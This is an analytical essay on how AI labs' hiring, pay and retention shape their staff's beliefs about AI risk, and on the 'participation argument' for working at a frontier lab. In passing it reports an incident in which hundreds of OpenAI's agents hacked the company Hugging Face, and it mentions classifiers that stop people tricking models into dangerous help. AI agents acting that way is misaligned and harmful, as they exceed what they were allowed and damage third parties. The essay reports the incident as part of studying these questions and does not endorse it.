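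Grace thought selection must explain some of the gap but considered two other explanations. AGI researchers might know something that others had yet to learn, or they might underestimate how long their own projects would take, as most people do. The data didn't help to choose between these explanations. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. Selection could produce this pattern by keeping sceptics out of AGI research. But the same pattern would appear if AGI researchers halved every estimate, because halving takes the most years off the longest forecasts. AI Impacts concluded that the bias was probably no larger than the gap, which was roughly two decades.

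People closer to AI have since proved more accurate, at least about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared AI predictions made in a 2022 tournament by experts in the relevant fields and by "superforecasters", people chosen for their general skill at prediction. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly says that the heads of AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although they are obviously a selected group, have money to raise and have been too optimistic.

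So a group formed by selection can still be closer to the truth than outsiders are. The joiners in the invented example are wrong only because the example assumes the true value is 0. But if lab staff are accurate about the speed of AI progress, that is little reason to trust them about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

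### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Vojta Kovarik (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AI labs in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk, including some lab staff, debate it. Kovarik imagines a company that must either take a 10% risk of destroying the world or accept a certain loss of 20% of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, so the gamble is the better choice. Kovarik then asks how the company could take the gamble even if every employee, knowing the true risk, would refuse.

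One way is selective hiring. If people's guesses about the risk vary around the true 10%, the company can hire those whose guesses are low enough that they find the risk acceptable. Its staff will then sincerely support the gamble. This is like the earlier example, except that the employer does the sorting. Kovarik adds that a company might also favour people who are too shy to speak up. He notes that none of this has to be planned, since firms tend to keep practices that help them make money.

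The other main mechanism is a collective action problem, which can silence staff who do see the danger. If the company fires anyone who objects and hires someone more compliant, the gamble goes ahead whatever any one employee does, so objecting looks pointless unless many people do it together. Everyone could oppose the decision and still go along with it. Kovarik concedes that replacing people causes delay and usually means hiring someone less skilled, and therefore advises people not to comply with things they oppose. The two mechanisms reinforce each other, because every doubter who leaves or is never hired is one fewer colleague for the remaining doubters to act with.

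Kovarik offered these as possible mechanisms and asked readers with inside knowledge which were real. Leogao, an OpenAI employee, gave the most informative reply in the comments. In leogao's view, selective hiring is "very real", but applicants do much of the selecting themselves. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who join and care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. The company rarely fires anyone for such worries, leogao said. Leogao doubted that keeping teams in the dark, another of Kovarik's mechanisms, had mattered much so far.

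Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI staff don't take extinction risk seriously, and that most probably don't take AGI seriously either. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and new arrivals from Google or Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them. If leogao is right, OpenAI's mission framing selects for belief in AGI much less than one would expect, and many staff are quiet because they see their work as just a job. This is one employee's impression from 2025. Another commenter instead attributed the staff's indifference to selection, because people with strong views on safety had stayed away or had felt sidelined and left.

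A third commenter thought Kovarik had missed something at least as important. Many staff think a risky decision is right because, if their company failed, its power would pass to less responsible people. The commenter found this reasoning sensible in principle but worrying in practice, since staff at so many different labs believe it about their own lab. Selection would produce this pattern even if the labs were identical. Suppose engineers separately estimate how good two equally good labs are, and join whichever looks better. If their estimates follow the same bell curve as before, staff at both labs will on average rate their own 1.1 points above the other.

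The idea that labs select staff by belief is useful only if some result would count against it. Kovarik noted in the comments that a lab might never ask about beliefs but still filter on them through something vague like "culture fit". In the same comment, Kovarik warned that anyone who finds no bias can always propose a more indirect mechanism.

### Labs that attract worried people

When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, key colleagues who were staying endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). This seems at first to be evidence against the idea that people join labs because they underrate the danger. If they did, Anthropic's staff should be unusually calm.

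A safety-focused lab selects for people who believe that taking part helps. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% without such a lab and 25% with it, while another puts it at 5% without the lab and 6% with it. The first has a reason to join and the second has a reason to stay away, although the first is far more worried. Researchers who asked only about the size of the danger would find the lab's staff more worried than outsiders, and might conclude that the staff had no bias towards their employer because the survey didn't measure whether they thought the lab helped.

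Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, described the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms. TechSpot quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. This is a critic's version of the participation argument. Coxon had just left, and his former colleagues might explain themselves differently.

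Selection on this belief changes which news leads to dissent. If the first engineer learns that AI is twice as dangerous as they thought, they now expect a 60% chance of catastrophe without the lab and 50% with it, so the lab's apparent benefit doubles from 5 percentage points to 10. Alarming test results may therefore make people with this belief more determined to stay. Their reasons for staying would weaken if they learned that the lab was speeding up its rivals, or that those rivals would have been just as careful without it. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab.

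People may also join a lab whose work they think is harmful overall if they expect to make it less harmful. They may join because they think the danger is high. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and, in the same announcement, said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. A real lab is therefore unlikely to be as unanimous as the one in the numerical example, because some of its staff may never have shared the general view of its work.

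### Selection among critics

A defender of the labs can reply that people who spend their working lives opposing AI companies have also selected themselves. In the example, suppose that engineers become active critics if their estimate is below −1. They make up another 16% of the pool, and their average estimate is about −1.5. Staff and critics are then about three points apart, although nobody on either side reasons badly and the truth is exactly halfway between them. The remaining 68%, whose average is correct, have the least reason to speak up. If good news then raises every estimate by 1, 84% of the pool will judge the work beneficial, but none of the critics will.

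This is a good objection to treating critics as a neutral standard. The staff's bias still matters more, because a lab's staff build and release the models, while critics have to persuade others to act. The objection also applies less to people who only decline to join. In the example, the estimates of everyone who stays out average about −0.3, much nearer the truth than the joiners' 1.5, because they are most of the pool. AI Impacts used the same reasoning to conclude that most of the bias in AI forecasts probably lay with the smaller, selected groups.

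In the example, if estimates fall by 1.5 and everyone who now judges the work harmful resigns, those who leave were the least enthusiastic of the joiners. But each of them once thought better of the lab than 84% of the pool did. Criticism from former staff is therefore harder to attribute to an initial dislike of the lab than criticism from people who never wanted to work there.

Measuring either bias would require asking people what they think before they choose a side. Researchers could survey doctoral students in machine learning about how each lab affects the chance of catastrophe, then record who applies, who gets an offer, who accepts and who leaves. Differences in belief between applicants and other students would show whom the labs attract, and differences between successful and unsuccessful applicants would show whom they select. Views that changed only after people joined would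 suggest the influence of colleagues or money. The same survey could follow students who went to work for campaign groups. Researchers would also need to check who failed to answer, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Labs could answer some of the questions from their own records. One commenter on Kovarik's essay asked whether a candidate's concern about catastrophic risk usually comes up in hiring, and whether it affects the decision. The commenter also asked how many employees who voice serious disagreement with the company's direction still work there two years later.

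## How AI labs recruit, pay and keep staff

Anthropic asks candidates about safety, and their answers appear to affect hiring. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee the company has nominated. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference.

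### Screening for commitment

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day. The stock question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that the process previously did not include it, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025. The screening also starts before the interviews. Design Gurus' *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?* reports that the application form asks why the person wants to work at Anthropic and that the company values the answer highly.

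It is harder to find out how many people these questions keep out. One Blind user told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A coaching firm says Anthropic's recruiters have told it that most candidates who fail do so in the culture interview. If so, Anthropic rejects more candidates for lacking commitment to the mission, or skill at displaying it, than for lacking coding ability. But the firm sells interview preparation, and Anthropic has published no pass rates.

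In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the stock question is meant to measure θ, the value a worker places on the mission apart from pay. It is a weak measure because a candidate loses nothing by giving the noble answer. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic offers to match the shares that employees give away, up to a quarter of their equity grant. Because giving away shares costs employees money, the proportion who take up the offer would be better evidence of their motives than anything they said when they applied, but Anthropic doesn't appear to publish that figure.

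The question also selects for a particular kind of commitment. It is easy to answer sincerely for candidates who think AI is extremely dangerous, but candidates who think Anthropic is making the danger worse would probably have trouble giving a sincere answer that also explained why they had applied. IGotAnOffer, another coaching firm, advises candidates to show some scepticism and not to repeat the company's manifestos, because Anthropic expects people to challenge its methods. If that is right, the interview may favour people who will argue once hired, which would support the thesis that committed staff object more. But a company can welcome arguments about how to pursue its mission and still hire almost nobody who rejects the participation argument behind it.

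OpenAI's published guidance is less pointed. The *Interview guide* says the company wants people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI", lists alignment with the mission among what it looks for, and recommends reading the Charter. OpenAI (2025) advises candidates to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" The company's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, told an audience that month that "people want to work with like-minded people", according to a recap by OpenAI. This is close to what Van den Steen's theory predicts, but Candela was describing a temperament, a liking for jumping into the unknown, more than a belief about AI. No public account suggests that OpenAI asks candidates to weigh the mission against their shares.

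Mark Zuckerberg made a different appeal when he announced Meta's new superintelligence group in mid-2025. He said Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence because it could afford the computing power, already had products with billions of users, and knew how to build hardware such as smart glasses (Jackson, 2025, *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful,’ Says OpenAI Remains Mission-Driven*). That would attract people who want to work on something enormous, whether or not they share Meta's view of its purpose.

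Anthropic also recruits on its reputation for safety. Lazzaro describes how Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic to do almost the same job. Because the work was so similar, his reasons for moving must have had much to do with the employer. He may have preferred Anthropic's stated purpose, or he may only have wanted a place where he could do the work, since OpenAI had never given his team the resources it promised.

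In July 2025, the heading on Anthropic's careers page was *Join the team making AI safe*. By November 2026, the heading invited people to shape how AI meets the world, but the wording of the seven staff values below it had not changed. The new heading is weak evidence that the company's purpose has changed, but it may appeal to people who would not have thought of themselves as joining a safety team.

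### Pay and the OpenAI Charter

A lab can also reward commitment after hiring. In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published the journalist Karen Hao's report on OpenAI, based on three days in its office and nearly three dozen interviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes Hao's finding that staff treated the Charter as "so sacred" that OpenAI tied their pay to how well they adhered to it.

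Tying pay to adherence to the Charter could either help or discourage an employee with a safety objection. An engineer who cites the Charter against a rushed release is following it on one reading, but it can also be read as supporting the release, and the manager who sets the engineer's pay decides which reading counts. Paying people for commitment also makes commitment harder to observe, because those who lack it have a reason to fake it.

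Hao's report documents Charter-linked pay at OpenAI in 2020, but there is little evidence about what happened to the practice afterwards, and it is unknown whether OpenAI still uses it. In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced the values on its careers page, according to Semafor's *OpenAI has quietly changed its ‘core values’*. The old list was "Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative, and Growth-oriented". The new one began with "AGI focus", and OpenAI's *Core values* adds that anything that doesn't help build safe, beneficial AGI is "out of scope". In a 2026 advertisement for a pay specialist, *Compensation Business Partner, GTM*, OpenAI says it wants pay to be competitive, equitable and aligned with its mission, which it describes as "to scale intelligently and ethically". The advertisement doesn't mention the Charter.

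### What Anthropic told its recruits

Critics in the AI safety community argue that Anthropic attracted people with assurances that it later dropped. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern left an October 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones. The critics say that prospective employees heard the same thing. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and its later releases have often done so too.

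Some Anthropic employees have answered informally that holding back was roughly the company's strategy for a time but never an explicit commitment. Its public statements from 2023 partly support them. Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", but it also said it had kept its first Claude model private until the gap with other public models had narrowed, which a recruit could easily have taken as a policy. The claim about recruits still rests on critics' accounts of private conversations, and without a written promise it is hard to tell a broken assurance from a misunderstanding.

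The critics also have documentary evidence that Anthropic dropped a written commitment. In its October 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will apply to more capable models, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions left this out, and the critics say Anthropic never announced the change. The omission makes the standard interview question awkward, because candidates have to say how they would feel about a sacrifice that the company had stopped promising in writing to prepare for.

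Anthropic has conceded a different complaint, about severance agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, said in 2024 that routinely using these agreements had conflicted with the company's mission, and that it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic can also point to decisions that seemed expensive. According to Axios, it lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unfettered use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether these decisions reduced its revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, Claude topped the US download charts that Axios cites for Apple's and Google's app stores.

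### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta's recruiting tested how much researchers at rival labs valued the mission relative to pay. Jackson reports that at least nine people left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence group amid talk of $100 million signing bonuses. According to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a small number of senior hires were getting extremely high offers, and that these were complex packages, not cash bonuses.

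Sam Altman replied in a message to OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*. He argued that other companies wanted AGI as a means to some other end, whereas for OpenAI it was "our top thing, and always will be". In the same message, he said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation and that its stock had much more room to rise than Meta's.

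Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly appealed to both pay and mission. He told staff that the company was "recalibrating comp", and that it had become too absorbed in product releases and should return to AGI, its "main quest". MokaHR, a recruitment software company, cites a report in The Information that soon afterward, in August, OpenAI awarded bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff at a cost of more than $1.5 billion, or roughly $1.5 million each.

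In Besley and Ghatak's model, even a lab with an attractive mission has to raise pay when a rival's offer is large enough. OpenAI's pay review therefore shows that its leaders did not expect the mission to make up for the whole pay gap for everyone they wanted to keep, but they may still have believed their slogan, and the mission may still have helped to keep staff.

The departures are also hard to interpret. They included Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Shuchao Bi and Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on some of OpenAI's main models, and three researchers who had set up its Zurich office after leaving Google DeepMind. Altman said that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's best people and had gone "quite far down their list", but he had a strong interest in saying so. Nine departures is a small number for a staff of thousands, but the share of offers accepted would be more informative, and neither company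 has published how many offers Meta made. Nine departures would mean that almost everyone accepted if Meta made ten serious offers to OpenAI staff, but that most people stayed if it made a hundred.

A safety mission did not guarantee that a lab's leaders would stay. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence solely to develop safe superintelligence, but its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta at the end of June. Gizmodo does not report his reasons.

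Anthropic looks like a better example of a mission keeping staff. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and said people were staying anyway. However, The Decoder reported that Anthropic was not a major target for Meta's recruiters, although OODA Loop reported that Zuckerberg made personal offers there too. Staff who turned Meta down may also have expected their Anthropic shares to become very valuable, in which case staying was partly a financial decision. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each person was offered, what shares they would have given up by leaving, and what they chose.

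### Who stays and who moves

Two companies have tried to measure movement between labs more broadly. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of new staff still at each lab two years after joining. These staff were hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It shared its results with Fortune, which reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

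| Lab | Staff still there after two years, from SignalFire | Hires per departure, from Nolan | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

The two-year figures are weaker evidence for the pull of Anthropic's mission than the headlines suggested. Anthropic beat Google DeepMind by only two percentage points, although DeepMind belongs to a large advertising company. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Everyone in the sample joined before Meta's 2025 offers, and some profiles will have been out of date. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that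 Anthropic and OpenAI were so small and young that their retention was hard to assess. According to Fortune (2025), rival companies had been using strict noncompete agreements, which can keep people in a job whatever they think of its purpose.

Ratios of hires to departures have a different problem because they depend on hiring as much as on leaving. If two labs each lose ten people, and one hires 20 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 2 and 10. The growth rates in the table allow a rough correction. If research and engineering staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew in 2025 at their average rates since 2022, then for every 100 such staff at the start of the year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. Anthropic still comes out well ahead, by about three to one rather than the roughly four to one that the raw ratios suggest.

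SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect the labs' sizes, because a larger lab has more people to lose. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an eight-to-one flow would mean that each OpenAI engineer was less than three times as likely to switch as each Anthropic engineer. SignalFire attributed some of the movement to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

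DeepMind staff have continued to move to rival labs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind made about 12 hires for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but that ratio had since fallen to about 2. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public.

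DeepMind is also the clearest recent case of mission drift. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and had embargoed some papers for six months. Stern's biologists had accepted lower salaries for the freedom to publish, so researchers would presumably value a job less after losing that freedom. Thirteen of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. This fits Besley and Ghatak's account of what happens when an employer changes its mission, but these people missed open-ended science, so their departures are little evidence of what staff would do if a lab became less careful.

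### Growth and dilution

Many current employees of frontier labs joined after the labs had become famous and rich. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025, saw it grow from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year. Exponent, a coaching firm, puts the total near 4,500 in early 2026 and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI plans to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI meets that target, at least four in ten of its staff will have joined during 2026, and those who were there when it had 1,000 employees will make up no more than about one in eight. At Anthropic's average growth rate, at least 60% of research and engineering staff at any time have been there less than a year.

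Pay has grown as well. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was giving staff an average of $1.5 million each in stock, about 34 times the average at other major technology companies before they went public, according to *OpenAI’s pay tops every major tech startup* (2025). Nolan writes that equity packages can now turn early employees into billionaires. Anthropic doesn't negotiate offers, but its shares are also a large part of the attraction. Large shareholdings may later give staff a reason to keep quiet, and may already be changing who applies. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons.

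The numerical example of belief selection, in which engineers joined a lab if their estimate of its value exceeded 1, can also show how growth might affect staff views. Suppose the lab wants to double its staff from the same pool and raises pay until it does. It will have to hire people with estimates as low as about 0.5, and the newcomers' estimates will average about 0.7. If the lab then drops a safety test and everyone's estimate falls by 1, all of the newcomers but none of the original staff will judge the work harmful.

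So dilution could make a lab's staff quicker to see a problem. But they might not speak up about it, because the newcomers in this example came for the pay and may not much mind. Leogao's impression that most OpenAI staff see their work as just a job suggests that many would not mind. A lab can also grow without lowering its hiring standards if the pool of willing applicants grows as fast as the lab does, and Anthropic still puts every candidate through the culture interview.

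Some of the growth is in jobs where one would expect little sorting by belief. SignalFire (2026) found that six frontier labs, taken together, had come to employ similar proportions of sales, marketing and design staff to large technology companies, and higher proportions of recruitment, finance and legal staff. A lab can hire hundreds of salespeople without changing what its safety researchers think, but doing so increases the number of their colleagues who have a direct interest in the next release. Headcounts and job titles can't show whether new researchers are less committed than earlier ones.

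### What staff say moves them

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier lab staff why they took their jobs. The best substitute is probably journalist Jasmine Sun's off-the-record conversations with researchers at the labs, which each lasted about an hour and covered the person's general views on AI and its effects. Sun described the conversations in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work on AI risk.

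Sun always asked what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years and thought the transition would be frightening for the young. Some kept building it because they were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some because they thought it was coming whatever they did, and others to secure their own future in case most people ended up in a "permanent underclass". A smaller group didn't mind whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that AIs take over, though Sun did not think this last view was common inside the labs.

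Sun chose the researchers informally, some were friends, and Sun didn't say how many held each view. Because the researchers were anonymous, nobody can check their accounts. But they also had less reason to repeat their employer's mission, which makes their answers more believable in that respect. French-Owen, who spoke publicly, described OpenAI more warmly. He said everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Most of the motives Sun heard are compatible with his account, since people who want to be on the winning side can also mean well.

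Sun also thought that social status affects what work people choose. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow AI down, and Sun believed that this puts impressionable young people off careers in safety. Technical safety research seemed less affected, partly because prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken about the risks. If Sun is right, some sorting happens when students decide what sort of engineer to become, years before any culture interview.

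The fear of a permanent underclass makes it harder to tell whether mission or money explains what staff do. Someone who expects AI to make most human labour worthless has an unusually strong reason to own shares in the company that builds it. A firm belief that AGI is close can therefore make a person care more about pay, even though it looks like evidence of commitment to the mission. Such a person would answer "Why OpenAI?" very well but might still leave for whichever lab offered the most promising stock.

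## What committed staff will accept

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In a public account of the decision, he put the chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He took the job even though he thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that nobody, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

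Belief selection can explain why some staff see little danger, but Carlsmith saw the danger and joined. Commitment to a mission may lead people like him to put up with long hours, secrecy, commercial compromises, and risks to people who never agreed to them. He described in some detail what he was accepting, but he is only one recruit, and an unusually reflective one who showed his account to Anthropic before publishing it.

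Carlsmith gave up some freedom of speech to work at Anthropic. He agreed to get the company's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. He can write what he likes on other subjects, including AI in general, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also expected informal pressures, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he found himself writing much less than he wanted to.

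He also worried that the company would change his beliefs, since people easily absorb the views of those around them. He had published his main views on AI before joining, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he wouldn't promise to resist every change of mind, because his colleagues might be right.

Finally, he accepted shares in the company, at least for now, while acknowledging that they would give him a financial reason to oppose costly safety decisions. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares were a tiny influence compared with colleagues, status and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. A reader pointed out that people are poor judges of what influences them.

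### The participation argument

Carlsmith does not think that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger of building it. In his view, the only good reason for a company to try is that somebody else may build it otherwise. This is the participation argument, which has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway.
2. This lab is more careful than its rivals.
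3. Being at the frontier gives the lab influence over how AI develops.
4. One's own presence makes the lab better.

**Powerful AI is coming anyway.** Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defended this premise in an interview with Robert Wiblin that July. His wife cofounded Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in it, so he is not a neutral witness. He argues that many AI companies don't want to slow down at all, because they doubt the risks or don't mind them. He thinks critics wrongly picture AI companies as wanting to go slowly but speeding up for fear of one another. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, many of its competitors would celebrate and find it easier to recruit. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, and losing the careful people would do more harm than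 the delay did good.

The weakness here is that the speed of the race depends partly on people who join it because they think it is unstoppable. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, came to think that the company was accelerating the race. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article on his views, reports that he believes competition from Anthropic may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Karnofsky could reply that these effects are small, but his estimate is a judgement for which he offered no calculation.

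The political situation has also changed since he gave it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the chief executives of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown that September. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) was optimistic that engineers could build the technical means of managing the pace. He thought political will and legal protection were missing, since companies that agreed to hold back together could currently face antitrust claims. If the executives mean what they say, the race is closer to a coordination problem than Karnofsky allowed. But a company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, and a single determined rival would be enough to keep the premise partly true.

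Staff at several labs believe their own employer is more careful than its rivals, so some of them must be wrong. Even the most careful lab may not be careful enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic, while praising some of the stands for which it has sacrificed a lot. Benton thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

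Carlsmith would accept much of this, since he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He replies that Anthropic should be compared with an AI industry without it, which he feels worse about. He adds that anyone making this comparison should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This makes the comparison difficult, because many of them might be working for governments, universities or independent testing organisations. Anthropic's greater caution is a good reason to choose it over OpenAI, but a weaker reason to work for a frontier lab at all.

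**Being at the frontier gives influence.** Karnofsky describes three ways a leading company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous help. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. And it can study powerful models and tell the world what they can do.

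Karnofsky supports the first of these with the example of cage-free egg campaigns. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. The companies often agreed quickly, sometimes after a handful of protesters turned up, and Karnofsky thinks they have kept perhaps half or more of their promises. He infers that companies will adopt measures that are cheap for them, even when a law would be very hard to pass. But the campaigners were outsiders, so the example supports putting pressure on AI companies at least as well as it supports working for one. Karnofsky's best answer is probably that somebody has to invent the cheap measures first, and that some of this work requires access to the most powerful models. He agrees that outside groups can have just as much impact.

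Leading by example also requires rivals who are willing to follow. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has treated its competitors as enemies, and that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. Carlsmith is instead wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing good things that would cripple its business.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. This objection is hard for committed employees to dismiss because it builds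 on their own reasoning. Anthropic can answer that it has pushed for regulation, brought in outside evaluators and delayed training its next model, all of which Zarkesh counts in its favour. Soares would presumably reply that this is much less than everything in its power.

**One's own presence makes the lab better.** For Carlsmith, this premise can be almost enough to justify working at a lab. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he would consider working there even if it didn't, as long as his own work was good on balance. He recognises the usual problem that an employee mostly strengthens whatever the employer is already doing.

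In the online post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024 or earlier), Remmelt Ellen argues that this problem applies even to safety researchers. Managers can move them onto product work they never signed up for, and a serious-looking safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians. A commenter replied that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, the lab will hire someone less concerned, so it will still get the good publicity but have fewer people who take the danger seriously. The commenter even recommended jobs in capabilities research, partly because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a professional safety researcher.

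This reply works best at labs where safety-minded people are scarce. Anthropic already screens candidates for commitment, so the next person in line for a job is likely to be committed too. One more committed employee might make a larger difference at a less careful lab. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the more careful a lab already is, the less each careful recruit adds. Carlsmith worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it.

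### Why the argument is hard to refute from inside

Once someone has accepted the participation argument, most news about AI companies can seem to support it.

| News | How a committed employee can interpret it |
|---|---|
| A rival behaves recklessly | The world needs a careful lab more than ever |
| A rival behaves responsibly | Our example is working, or the rival is only pretending |
| Our lab keeps a costly promise | We are as good as we hoped |
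| Our lab breaks a promise | It needs careful people inside more than ever |

Each of these interpretations can be reasonable on its own. A reckless rival does make a careful lab more valuable, and a lab that is becoming less careful may need its most conscientious staff to stay. But if the same person uses all of them, nothing that happens could count as a reason to leave.

Zarkesh describes something like the second row. 杨 reports that when OpenAI published data on how fast its training was improving, Zarkesh thought people at Anthropic were inclined to treat the release as a competitive move. If OpenAI were sincere about safety, people at Anthropic would have had to ask again whether pushing the frontier was making the world better.

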